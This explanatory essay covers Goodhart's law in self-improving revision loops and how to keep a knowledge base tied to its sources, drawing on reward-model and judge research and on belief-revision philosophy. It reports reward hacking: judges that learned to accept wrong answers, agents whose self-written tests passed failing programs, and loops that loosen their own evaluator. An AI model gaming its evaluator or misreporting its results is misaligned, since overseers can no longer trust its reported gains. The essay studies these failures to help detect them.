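*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for high noise. The winner's curse is one example. Another is a language-model judge that arbitrarily scores some wordings slightly higher than others that are equally good. The loop will collect the higher-scoring wordings, and the judge will score them higher on new questions too.

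Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the size of the effect. If the true values $G$ and the noise $Z$ are independent and normal, a candidate whose score $M$ is $m$ points above average should truly be better than average by

$$m \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If true values have a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, a candidate that scores 5 points above the mean has a true value only 1 point above it, on average. Candidates with higher scores are still better on average.

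In *extremal* Goodhart, the score tracks quality among ordinary versions, but selection pushes the system beyond them. Among the shop's usual answers, those closest to the key were probably the most direct. By Edit 3 no padding was left, so the loop cut a condition. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and notes that the extremal form is harder to anticipate.

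*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it. Suppose the shop's most reliable entries cite a page of the manual because careful employees add citations. If a judge therefore gives credit for page numbers, a proposer that adds one to every entry will raise the score without correcting anything.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. If the shop pays a contractor for each point gained, the contractor may discover that the judge favours answers beginning "According to our manual" and start every answer that way. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect when incentives cause it, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

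The harm from selection also depends on how often the evaluator makes very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect. If very large errors are much more common than very large differences in true value, an extreme score usually comes from an extreme error, so among the top scorers a higher score can go with a lower true value. In a loop that tries thousands of candidates, an evaluator that is usually accurate but occasionally gives nonsense a perfect score may therefore be more dangerous than one that is often slightly wrong.

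### Optimizing against a learned scorer

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a scorer trained on comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a system optimizes against such a scorer for too long. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this "gold" scorer to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each smaller scorer and checked the results with the gold one.

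They optimized answers in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the scorer picks one. In reinforcement learning, the scores are used to gradually change the model itself. The team used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to track how far the optimized answers had moved from the original ones. For best-of-n, it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers.

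The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the small scorer's own score went on rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scorer and the method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score would peak when choosing among about 150 answers, and the gain would vanish only at about 24 million. The team fitted the best-of-n formula to data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed the formula's prediction up to 60,000.

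Larger scorers and more training comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the scorers were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues point out that regressional Goodhart with normal noise can't explain the fall, because under their formula a higher score always means a better answer on average. Some other form of Goodhart's law, or non-normal noise, must have caused it.

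The gold scorer was a larger model of the same family as the small scorers, so the experiment measured how far they diverged from that model, not from people. But later studies found the same pattern under other conditions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate scorer. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticises earlier work for taking the scorer as given, and treats the amount of preference data used to train the scorer and the distance the system may move as separate budgets.

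### Audits that share the judge's bias

An audit uses fresh cases, but its grader may have the same faults as the judge that guided the loop. Chen and colleagues write the audit score as

$$\hat a(c) = u(c) + \lambda\, b(c) + \xi(c)$$

Here $u$ is again the true value, $b$ is the judge's bias and $\xi$ is noise, while $\lambda$ measures how much of that bias the audit grader shares. It is 0 for a grader with unrelated errors and 1 for the same judge used in the same way. If the noise averages zero for every version the loop could select, the expected audited gain exceeds the true gain by exactly

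$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[b(\text{final}) - b(\text{start})\big]$$

Suppose the true gain is 1 point, the bias grows by 6 points and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Ignoring noise, the gain measured in the loop is 1 + 6 = 7 points, and the gain measured in the audit is 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 points. A reader would probably conclude that the loop had overfitted somewhat but more than half of its measured gain was real, when only a seventh of it was. With the same bias, a system that had become 2 points worse would still pass the audit with a gain of 1 point.

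The 7 and the 4 alone don't determine the true gain. They also fit a true gain of 4 points with an unbiased audit, or a true loss of 2 points with bias growth of 9 points and $\lambda$ of two-thirds. Chen and colleagues conclude that estimating $\lambda$ requires a reference grader whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias. This could be a program that checks the claimed property directly, a panel of experts with measured agreement, or a fixed set of labelled cases.

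If the shop audited its final version on new questions with the same word-overlap grader, $\lambda$ would be 1, and the audit would repeat the error. Auditing with a language model from another company might lower $\lambda$, but wouldn't necessarily.

### A judge that learned to accept wrong answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, provides data for estimating $\lambda$. A language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote several answers to each school math problem in a set and judged them without seeing the correct answers. Training then made the answers it had accepted more likely and those it had rejected less likely. After two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 72% to 94%, but accuracy, measured by a hidden check against the answer key, had stayed at about 20%.

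The judge caused the inflation. When Zhou replaced its verdicts with the hidden check and kept the rest of the training the same, there was no inflation and accuracy rose by 3 points. The wrong answers the judge passed were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but they contained arithmetic mistakes.

Other judges then graded the same answers. The last column shows the estimated $\lambda$, which is each judge's growth in bias divided by that of the judge used in training.

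| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65% | 91% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all agree | 44% | 55% | 0.4 |

These estimates are rough and come from one training run. Llama's low figure doesn't make it a good auditor, since after training it accepted 65% of correct answers and 57% of wrong ones. Requiring all three judges to agree didn't solve the problem, and using that requirement as the reward in training raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%.

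Zhou found that the judges did much better if they had to work out their own answer before comparing it with the one they were judging. On a sample of 128 problems, Qwen3-4B accepted 72% of the wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the answer, but about 1% when it had to write down its own answer first. This only works if the judge can solve the problem. In a test on programming tasks, the smallest judge did slightly worse when told to write its own answer first, because its solutions were mostly wrong.

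Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning at length. Only wrong answers can inflate the acceptance rate, so the rate can exceed true accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason and began at 84% accuracy, the gap between acceptance rate and true accuracy was 9 points instead of 74. In a repetition with a Gemma model, two of five runs showed no inflation.

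The effect doesn't require training. In another experiment, a judge picked the best of 16 programs for each task. Compared with using a single program, this raised the share of programs that worked only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and that share grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. Nearly all the apparent progress was false, although the true score didn't fall as it did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

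### Agents that write their own tests

Some agents write both the program they are improving and the tests that judge it. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to do this for five Atari games over ten rounds. A hidden evaluation measured how well the programs played.

In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests. Yet 15 of the programs did worse in the hidden evaluation than a player making random moves. Six of these were Pong programs that lost every point, scoring −21, only slightly below the random player's average of −20.7. The other nine failures were clearer; GPT-5.5, for example, gave its Seaquest program a perfect score, but the program earned no points. The hidden evaluation changed how the games responded to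 the controls in ways the agents couldn't observe, so unfamiliar conditions may explain some of the gap.

Stricter rules for the agents' tests didn't help much. In the game Breakout, the researchers tried allowing only changes that made the tests harder, and separately required each program to beat a trivial opponent. Under either rule, four of the six models ended up with worse programs than with no rule.

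The researchers then added a sealed audit that ran the new and current programs on hidden cases and kept the current one if the new one was clearly worse. The agent learned only whether the new program passed. With the audit, all six models did better in Breakout than with no protection, and Gemini-3-Flash's average score rose from 7.9 to 30.0. When the agents could see the audit scores, one model's average fell from 35.1 to 12.7, though its results varied widely between runs.

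The outside evidence may explain less of this gain than the comparison suggests. In a smaller trial with equal numbers of proposals, the average score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with the sealed audit. The average was 13.9 under a rule that let the agent keep its old program when its own tests favoured the old one, so much of the benefit came from not throwing away good programs.

Guo and colleagues also give a formal reason why an agent may need outside evidence. For any acceptance rule, let $p$ be the chance of rejecting a good change and $q$ the chance of accepting a bad one. If the rule uses only evidence the agent can see, then

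$$p + q \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how differently that evidence is distributed for good and bad changes. If TV is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, while deciding by coin flip gives 1. The result doesn't mean that an agent's own tests are always uninformative, only that no cleverer reading of weak evidence can make up for its weakness.

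The audit is also a limited evaluator. In one run, it accepted a program whose audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2 while its performance in the hidden evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

### Changing the evaluator during the loop

If the evaluator is wrong, someone ought to correct it, but the correction changes what the scores mean. Suppose the shop notices the problem with Edit 3 and rewrites the key for the 12 questions as "within 30 days for unopened goods".

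| Version | Answer | Score with old key | Score with new key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | within 30 days for unopened goods | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| Edit 1 | within 30 days if unopened | 71.0 | 70.7 |
| Edit 2 | within 30 days, unopened | 72.3 | 71.6 |
| Edit 3 | within 30 days | 74.0 | 70.0 |

A proposer now suggests restoring the original wording, which scores 74.0 with the new key. The current version, Edit 3, also has a score of 74.0 in the revision log, but that score was calculated with the old key. If the acceptance rule compares these two numbers, it will reject the correction because the score hasn't risen. The shop needs to score Edit 3 again with the new key.

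Rescoring saved versions puts them on a common scale, but it leaves out proposals that the loop rejected under the old key unless the shop tests those again too. Rescoring also can't establish that the new key is right. The new key is also biased, because it marks down Edits 1 and 2, which are just as correct as the original.

A loop that revises its own evaluator could also raise its scores by making the evaluator more lenient. In the census by Chen and colleagues, 14 of the 90 self-described recursive self-improvement studies let the system change its own evaluator, scoring criteria or tests. Eight of those had no fixed external reference to govern the changes.

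One such study, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, does check each new evaluator against fixed labels or other objective results. This makes the evaluators comparable with one another but, as Chen and colleagues point out, not the outputs they grade. The panel that scored the system's mathematical prover included the system's own evolved grader. Without that grader, the prover scored 4.03 against 4.08 for a human-designed baseline, so its apparent lead disappeared.

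Human judgments can serve as the reference. *SEEK* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator of search results at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Its written criteria change only when several disagreements with human reviewers point to the same gap. The developers then test the revised criteria on new examples of the problem and on a frozen set of older cases, to check that fixing one fault doesn't bring back another.

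Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify by Doing*, tried to revise an evaluator without outside scores. The old and new evaluators each report on the same outputs, and a fixed reviewer, also a language model, judges which report has better evidence. The new evaluator replaces the old one only if the reviewer picks its report in both orders of presentation. On 600 office-automation tasks, the full method succeeded 37.0% of the time, compared with 35.4% when the evaluator stayed the same. Each figure varied by nearly 2 points between runs, so the benefit is uncertain, although the average was also higher on two other sets of tasks. A different method that used the official scores during its search reached 42.6%. This probably overstates the value of outside feedback, since the same scores also measured the method's final success rate.

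A fixed reference can restore a common scale and show when a new evaluator repeats old mistakes. It misses faults that none of its cases expose, and it can go out of date, as the shop's key would if the return period changed to 14 days. Repeated use also creates adaptive dependence, this time between the reference and the evaluator.

In Zhou's results, Qwen3-14B accepted 57% of the wrong answers from before training and 77% of those from after it, so a reference made only of earlier answers would have made the judge look better than it was on the later ones. Chen and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's agreement with the reference on outputs produced after optimization. The shop would therefore need to keep its old graded answers unchanged for comparison and have people grade some of the program's new answers too.

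## How a revision drifts from the evidence behind it

Correcting an evaluator helps with future edits, but the knowledge base still contains everything the loop accepted earlier. To decide which entries to trust, the shop has to check what supports each one now. An entry has *drifted from its evidence* if, after several revisions, it makes a claim that its recorded source doesn't support, even though every edit passed the evaluator.

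A drifted entry can still be true. If the shop's staff had started taking back opened goods as a favour, the unconditional rule from Edit 3 would happen to be true, but the source listed beside it still wouldn't support it.

### The returns rule, edit by edit

Suppose each entry has a source field, and the field for the returns rule refers to page 12 of the manual. The proposer rewrites the rule's text but leaves the source field unchanged.

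| Version | Text of the entry | Recorded source | Does page 12 support it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | within 30 days for unopened goods | page 12 | yes | 70.0 |
| Edit 1 | within 30 days if unopened | page 12 | yes | 71.0 |
| Edit 2 | within 30 days, unopened | page 12 | yes | 72.3 |
| Edit 3 | within 30 days | page 12 | no | 74.0 |

After Edit 3, the entry has a page reference and three successful tests behind it, so it looks better supported than it did at the start. A reviewer who compared each version with the previous one would find only small cuts. These can add up to a large change in meaning, so the reviewer needs to compare the current text with page 12.

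Drift can also spread from one entry to another. Suppose the proposer next writes an entry saying that customers who have tried a pair of headphones and dislike the sound can return them within 30 days. The new entry cites the returns entry as its source, and the returns entry supports it, but page 12 doesn't.

### When the score becomes the reason

The proposer based Edits 1 and 2 on both the manual and the score, but Edit 3 on the score alone. The acceptance rule treated all three edits the same way.

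*From Answers to Policies* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reproduces in full a medical prompt with a similar problem. GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts and keeps those that score well, produced it using 50 cases of rare disease. One rule in the prompt lists five findings from a single case, gives "the accepted top diagnosis" for them, and warns against ranking any of five better-known syndromes higher. The only reason given is that the answer key accepted this diagnosis. Another rule in the same list links cataracts, a small head and sensitivity to sunlight with Cockayne syndrome, which a medical textbook would support. A doctor couldn't tell from the scores which rule had medical evidence behind it.

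The team also ran a second method on the same 50 cases. Its notes describe a similar combination, delayed bone growth with delayed development, as weak evidence that shouldn't settle the diagnosis, while the GEPA prompt presents its combination as a sign of something specific. Both pieces of advice come from versions selected for their scores.

The GEPA prompt did help with new patients. It raised how often the correct disease ranked first from 42.0% to 62.0% on the 50 development cases, and from 33.1% to 46.2% on 320 new cases. The gain was 7 percentage points smaller on the new cases, but with so few development cases, that difference could be chance. Nguyen and colleagues were comparing GEPA with their own system, so they had an interest in finding faults with it.

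### Changes that arrive in a bundle

A score for the whole system can't show which of several simultaneous changes helped. Suppose a proposer corrects the shop's delivery charge, which fixes five answers, but in the same edit misstates how long refunds take, which makes two others wrong. The score rises by 3 points, so both changes stay.

STACKFEED, the system that edited the documents on Pony, also bundles its changes, pooling the edits to all its documents before scoring the result. Gupta and colleagues also used it on a small knowledge base about upgrading Java programs. The system added 15 entries, expanded 23 and corrected 9, and the share of successful upgrades rose from 43.7% to 46.1% with one language model and from 58.8% to 61.7% with another. The larger gain averages about 0.06 percentage points for each of the 47 changes. Measuring such a small effect for each change would take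 a very large test, and some of the changes may have made results worse.

STACKFEED's critic selects which documents to blame by judging what went wrong, without measuring what each edit achieved. A simpler system that Gupta and colleagues built for comparison added advice about two unrelated functions to a document on sparse matrices. The search program had retrieved that document for failed questions about those functions.

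Wrong answers can also come from faults outside the knowledge base. Gupta and colleagues note that the model may reason badly or the search may return the wrong documents, and they assume an expert identifies the faulty part. In the Pony experiments, a compiler took the expert's place. A compiler can report a missing question mark, but it can't determine whether the documents failed to explain the rule or the model ignored them.

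Even a single revision can improve results for a different reason than its designer had in mind. In one investigation, Nguyen and colleagues' system revised a document search, and the results improved on a small test. The proposed explanation was a better final query, but the order in which the documents had turned up was evidence against it. The revision had combined two changes, so the improvement alone couldn't show what caused it.

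### When the source goes or changes

A revision loop tests only proposed edits, so it doesn't review an entry that nobody proposes to change. If a shop withdraws the page its returns entry was based on, the entry remains in the knowledge base. The evaluator may still reward it, because the answer key came from the same page.

If an employee notices the fault in the returns entry and restores the word "unopened", the headphones entry will still allow customers to return goods they have tried. Its source still exists under the same name, so a check for missing sources would find nothing wrong. Detecting the change requires a record of which version of the source the proposer relied on.

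*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu et al., 2026) describes a system at Meta that keeps such a record. The system investigates infrastructure failures using stored diagnostic procedures, called skills, and workflows that combine them. When it loads a workflow, it checks that every skill in it still exists and is enabled, and it logs the version of each skill it uses. The check can miss a skill whose content has changed for the worse, but engineers can use the log to find the investigations that relied on it.

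### Keeping track of reasons

In 1979, Jon Doyle published a program that handled withdrawn sources automatically. It is usually called a truth maintenance system, though he preferred "reason maintenance". *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) connects it with the *foundations* approach in philosophy, on which a rational person holds a belief if and only if they have a satisfactory reason for it. Each derived belief needs at least one noncircular chain of reasons leading back to basic beliefs.

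In Doyle's program, each piece of information is a *node*, which is either "in" (currently held) or "out". A reason has the form

$$(I, O, c)$$

where $c$ is the conclusion. The program must hold $c$ if every node in the list $I$ is in and every node in the list $O$ is out. A basic belief has a reason with two empty lists.

The shop's entries could form a network in which $M$ is the rule on page 12 and $R$ is the knowledge base entry copied from it.

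- $(\{\}, \{\}, M)$: the manual page is a basic belief.
- $(\{M\}, \{\}, R)$: the entry follows from the manual.
- $(\{R\}, \{\}, W)$: someone copied the entry into a notice on the shop's website, $W$.
- $(\{W\}, \{\}, R)$: the proposer later found the notice and listed it as a second source for the entry.
- $(\{R\}, \{X\}, S)$: sale goods have the same return period, $S$, unless there is an exclusion for them, $X$.

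| Event | M | R | W | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, with no exclusion | in | in | in | in |
| The shop excludes sale goods | in | in | in | out |
| The shop withdraws page 12 instead | out | out | out | out |

In the last row, the website notice and the entry still support each other. A program that checked only whether every entry had a surviving source would keep both. Doyle's rule against circular support removes them, along with the claim about sale goods. If the notice had come independently from the shop's lawyers, it would be a basic belief and the entry would survive.

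This handles withdrawn sources and, if each version of an entry has its own node, changed ones. It can't detect a false reason, so somebody still has to read the source to check that it supports the entry. Doyle's program attaches no meaning to its nodes, so if the proposer recorded page 12 as the reason for "within 30 days", the program would accept that and keep the entry for as long as page 12 stayed in.

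### Revision without recorded reasons

Under the *coherence* approach, a person may keep a belief as long as it fits with their other beliefs, regardless of where it came from. When new information arrives, they should change their beliefs as little as possible. The best-known formal version is the AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985.

The theory represents a person's beliefs by a set $K$, usually one that includes all its own logical consequences. There are three operations. Expansion, $K + \alpha$, adds the claim $\alpha$. Contraction, $K \div \alpha$, removes it, along with enough other beliefs that it no longer follows from the rest. Revision, $K * \alpha$, adds $\alpha$ and keeps the set consistent. Revision is equivalent to removing the opposite claim and then adding the new one:

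$$K * \alpha = (K \div \neg\alpha) + \alpha$$

Making the smallest possible change doesn't determine which claim to give up. Suppose the shop's knowledge base contains the claims that ordinary goods have a 30-day return period and that sale goods have the same period as ordinary ones. The shop then learns that sale goods have 14 days. It must give up one of the two claims, but logic alone doesn't settle which. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by *epistemic entrenchment* and giving up the less entrenched ones first.

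The postulates restrict the ordering but leave most of it open. A shop could rank its entries by how much each had raised the score. The wording from Edit 3 would then be more entrenched than the manual's rule, and if the two conflicted, the shop would discard the rule.

A suitable ordering can, however, do some of the work of recorded reasons. When the shop gives up $M$, the theory keeps $R$ exactly when

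$$M < M \lor R$$

which means that the claim "$M$ or $R$" is more entrenched than $M$ alone. If $R$ rests only on $M$, the shop should rank the two equally, and $R$ will disappear when $M$ does. If $R$ has independent support, "$M$ or $R$" should rank higher, and $R$ will stay. Gärdenfors argued in 1990 that recorded reasons are therefore superfluous, as well as expensive to process and unlike anything people do. Doyle replies that someone has to update the ordering whenever the reasons change, which costs at least as much as updating the reasons themselves. He also argues that the two approaches are closer than their supporters suppose, since his program tries to stay near its previous state when it revises.

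Another limitation of a set of current beliefs is that it does not record how they were reached. Rott (1999), in *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief*, looks for a coherence theory that is sensitive to earlier changes, and proposes representing a belief state as a function of a sequence of inputs. Two knowledge bases with the same entries but different histories could then respond differently to the same correction.

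There is also no simple rule for using coherence to decide which revisions to accept. According to *Measuring Change and Coherence in Evaluating Potential Change in View*, a person has to balance the size of a change against how much better it makes their beliefs explain one another. Requiring at least one new explanatory link for every belief added or dropped doesn't work as a general rule.

### Do reasons cost too much to keep?

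In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman gave the main argument against tracking the reasons for one's beliefs. People rarely remember why they came to believe something, and trying to remember would clutter their minds with information they don't need. If they had to drop every belief whose justification they couldn't remember, they would lose most of what they believe. Harman therefore proposed the weaker requirement that people drop a belief when they positively believe their reasons for it were no good.

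Harman drew on experiments on *belief perseverance*. In a 1975 study, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, and told them they had done well or badly. The researchers had made up these results in advance, and later told the students so. Students who had heard they did well still rated their ability higher than those who had heard they did badly. Harman argued that people in this position may be rational, because they have drawn further conclusions about themselves and no longer remember that those conclusions came from the false results.

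*Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) defends the ordinary judgment that people are irrational to keep a belief after a debriefing discredits its basis, without relying on the foundations approach. It argues that a debriefing gives students the positive belief Harman requires, that their original reasons were no good, so they should have given up their conclusions on the coherence view too. This argument works for every conclusion only if the students could still tell which ones had come from the test. In a second experiment, Ross and his colleagues also explained perseverance to the students, which largely removed the effect.

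Harman's point about clutter is reasonable for people but barely applies to a knowledge base, because a page reference takes up almost no space and the program doesn't have to read it to answer a customer. Most of the work is checking that the page supports the text. The poor results of the language-model checker in *Memory Is a Derivation* suggest that this checking is hard to automate cheaply.

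The shop can face a situation much like the debriefing cases. When someone discovers that the grader rewards omissions, the shop learns that one of its reasons for many past edits was bad, and both approaches then require it to reconsider those edits. But without a revision log, the shop can't tell which edits they were, and on Harman's view it might be entitled to keep them all. That may be a fair judgment of someone who has lost the records, but it doesn't give a designer a good reason not to keep records.

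### Undercutting the support of a score

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of evidence that can defeat a reason. A *rebutting defeater* is a reason to believe the opposite. An *undercutting defeater* weakens the connection between the reason and the conclusion without supporting the opposite. For example, if a wall looks red and a visitor then learns that a red lamp is shining on it, the wall's appearance no longer supports the belief that it is red, but the lamp isn't evidence that the wall is some other color.

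Learning how someone selected a score can weaken it as evidence in the same way. Suppose a useless edit has a 5% chance of producing a certain rise in the score. If the proposer tried one edit and saw that rise, the result is fairly good evidence that the edit helped. If the proposer independently tried 20 edits and reported only the best, chance alone would probably produce such a rise, so the report is weak evidence that the edit helped, though the number of attempts doesn't show that the edit is wrong.

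How much support is lost depends on how easily a wrong entry could have scored just as well. Suppose five test questions depend on the proposer's guess about the telephone line, and only "eight" makes all five answers correct. Trying every hour of the day first would hardly weaken the evidence, because a wrong hour would have failed. But the test would show only that "eight" agrees with the answer key, so the entry would be only as reliable as the key.

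Doyle's notation can express an undercutting defeater. Let $G$ be the observed gain in the score, $E$ the entry, and $F$ the claim that the gain came from selection or a faulty grader. The reason

$$(\{G\}, \{F\}, E)$$

supports the entry as long as $F$ is out. If $F$ comes in, this reason fails, although another reason may still support the entry. For the shop's Edits 1 and 2, the manual does so, and they can stay. The telephone entry has no other support and needs checking. Edit 3 is worse off, because page 12 rebuts it. If a fresh audit later showed that the suspected gain was real, $F$ would go out and the score would count again.

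Automatically rolling back every edit whose score has been called into doubt would therefore go too far. The developers of *Infinity Machine* faced a similar decision about eight versions whose measured improvements were at least partly due to a faulty scorer. Fixing the scorer removed some or all of the evidence for those versions, but only retesting them could show whether they were worse.

### Remedies that work before anyone knows why

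Demanding a source for every entry would exclude some well-justified beliefs. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided 12 sailors with scurvy into pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Nobody isolated vitamin C until around 1930, but a ship's doctor who had seen citrus fruit work repeatedly had good reason to prescribe it long before then.

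Outcome evidence can justify an instruction on its own if the outcome is the one that matters and someone has compared the instruction with an alternative. For an entry such as "answer in one sentence", customers' reactions may be the only possible evidence. Advice on writing Pony code is similar, because code that compiles and passes its tests has largely achieved its purpose.

By contrast, the shop's policy determines whether the returns rule is true, and good scores can't change the policy. The results for Edit 3 justify the claim that this wording scores well against this key, but it is a mistake to treat them as support for the claim in the entry.

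The later history of scurvy also shows why it matters to know the reason a remedy works. In the 1860s the Royal Navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, because people who thought the acid prevented scurvy saw the two as equivalent. Lime juice contained much less vitamin C, and the navy's processing and storage destroyed some of that. Scurvy returned on some long expeditions. The evidence from lemons hadn't covered limes, and without the correct explanation nobody could tell which features of the remedy were safe to change. Similarly, a proposer that shortens a successful entry without knowing why it worked can't tell which parts are safe to cut.

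### What a reliabilist needs from the evaluator

The strongest case for relying on outcomes alone comes from reliabilism. In Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can give a reason. If a revision loop mostly accepts correct entries, a lucky guess that the loop accepts may be as justified as a quotation from the manual.

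The process includes the proposer as well as the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator accepts 80% of correct entries and 5% of incorrect ones.

| Proposed entries that are correct | Accepted entries that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 1% | 14% |

With the same evaluator, the process can therefore be reliable if the proposer is careful and unreliable if the proposer mostly guesses. Weak checks of sources don't solve this problem either. If a checker admitted 90% of supported entries and 85% of unsupported ones, an even mixture of the two would go from 50% supported to only 51%.

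Overall reliability isn't enough either, because an evaluator can be good at judging one kind of entry and bad at another. The shop's grader would catch most wrong delivery charges, but it gives higher scores to edits that remove conditions. How reliable a process is depends on how broadly it is described, and philosophers call a version of this the *generality problem*. For the shop, the useful description is the narrowest one with enough cases to measure an error rate, such as "edits that delete words from a policy".

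The evaluator also has to stay reliable once its results are used to select revisions. The judge in Zhou's experiment accepted far more wrong answers after training than before, so measuring its reliability at the start wouldn't have justified trusting its later judgments.

Laurence BonJour raised a more basic objection in 1980. He imagined Norman, a reliable clairvoyant with no evidence of his power, whose clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour thought this belief was irrational even though its source was reliable. A reliabilist can reject that judgment, but a shop deciding what to tell its customers has a practical reason to accept it, because if nobody has audited the loop, the shop can't distinguish a reliable process from an unreliable one that happens to produce high scores.

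### Rewriting that wears away detail

Some systems lose the reasons for their entries when they rewrite those entries. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, the notes suddenly shrank because the model rewrote the whole collection at once. The paper calls this "context collapse" and proposes keeping each note as a separate item with an identifier, and adding or changing a few items at a time. Unedited notes then keep their exact wording.

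Each note also has two counters, one for how often it has helped and one for how often it has harmed. These could provide evidence about how individual notes affect outcomes, which a single score for the whole system doesn't. But in the second set of medical notes described earlier, for which Nguyen and colleagues used this method, each of the first 23 notes has a stable identifier and both counters at zero.

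STACKFEED also makes small edits. Each specifies only a place in a document and, where needed, the new text, with no field for a reason. A language model rated the edits to the Pony documents at about 4.6 out of 5 for how well they fitted the surrounding text. For a collection of outdated news articles, the rating was only 1 with two of the three models tested, even though answer accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points. Gupta and colleagues regard some incoherence as natural when the facts in an article change. But an old article can then contain facts that its reporters never wrote, under a title and date that suggest they did. Adding the new facts as separate entries with their own sources would avoid this, but Gupta and colleagues point out that readers and programs may then retrieve the outdated version too.

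### Storing the case behind each rule

In the late 1980s, Paul Compton and R. Jansen developed *ripple-down rules*, a way to preserve reasons, while maintaining a program that interpreted thyroid tests at a medical institute in Sydney. They noticed that experts seldom explain how they reach a conclusion, and instead justify it in terms that suit the case in front of them. The same justification may be wrong in another case, so Compton and Jansen concluded that a program should keep each rule in the context in which the expert gave it.

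In the shop, such a system might start with the rule "if the customer asks about returning goods, answer 30 days". It stores the case that prompted the rule, a customer with an unopened kettle. When a customer with opened headphones gets the wrong answer, an employee doesn't rewrite the rule. She attaches an exception to it, as follows:

1. The system shows her the stored kettle case beside the new one.
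2. She picks a difference that explains why the answer should change, here that the headphones are open.
3. The system adds "unless the goods are open" with the new answer, and stores the headphones case as the reason for the exception.

The exception can't change the answer for the kettle, because its condition doesn't apply there. Anyone who later wonders why the exception exists can look up the headphones case.

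Stored cases protect only the distinctions they contain. If the first stored case were the only one, the shop's Edit 3 would still pass, because "within 30 days" is a correct answer about an unopened kettle. Stored cases can also go out of date, and an employee may have to add the same exception in several places because each rule belongs to one context. But a later proposer who wanted to remove "unless the goods are open" as padding would first see the case of the customer who made it necessary.

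### A correction that old records made possible

*Beyond Memory* (Saboia Moreira and Sweet, 2026) describes a project in which saved details later exposed an error. Two researchers were building a program that reads manufacturers' websites and answers a fixed list of 20 questions about each company. They and their coding assistants kept notes in a wiki, a set of linked pages to which people add corrections without deleting the earlier text. Two early experiments had reported answers to all 20 questions.

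While testing a later version, one researcher noticed an answer that cited "Prior knowledge" of the company as its source. The model had filled a gap from its training instead of the website, so the researcher began to doubt the earlier totals too. It turned out the program had counted every reply as an answer, including honest ones such as "not visible on this page".

| Experiment | Original claim | After the audit | New run with the fault corrected |
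|---|---|---|---|
| First manufacturer | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Second manufacturer | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The researcher could audit the old experiments without repeating them because the wiki had kept a summary of each run that included the reply to every question, not just the totals. The audited runs did worse than the new ones partly because the fault had also made the program stop reading too early.

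The corrected figures are limited because the audit searched for phrases that signal a non-answer, so it could have missed answers that the model made up without admitting it. Saved replies can show that the program answered "not visible", but checking a confident answer requires the web page as it was at the time.

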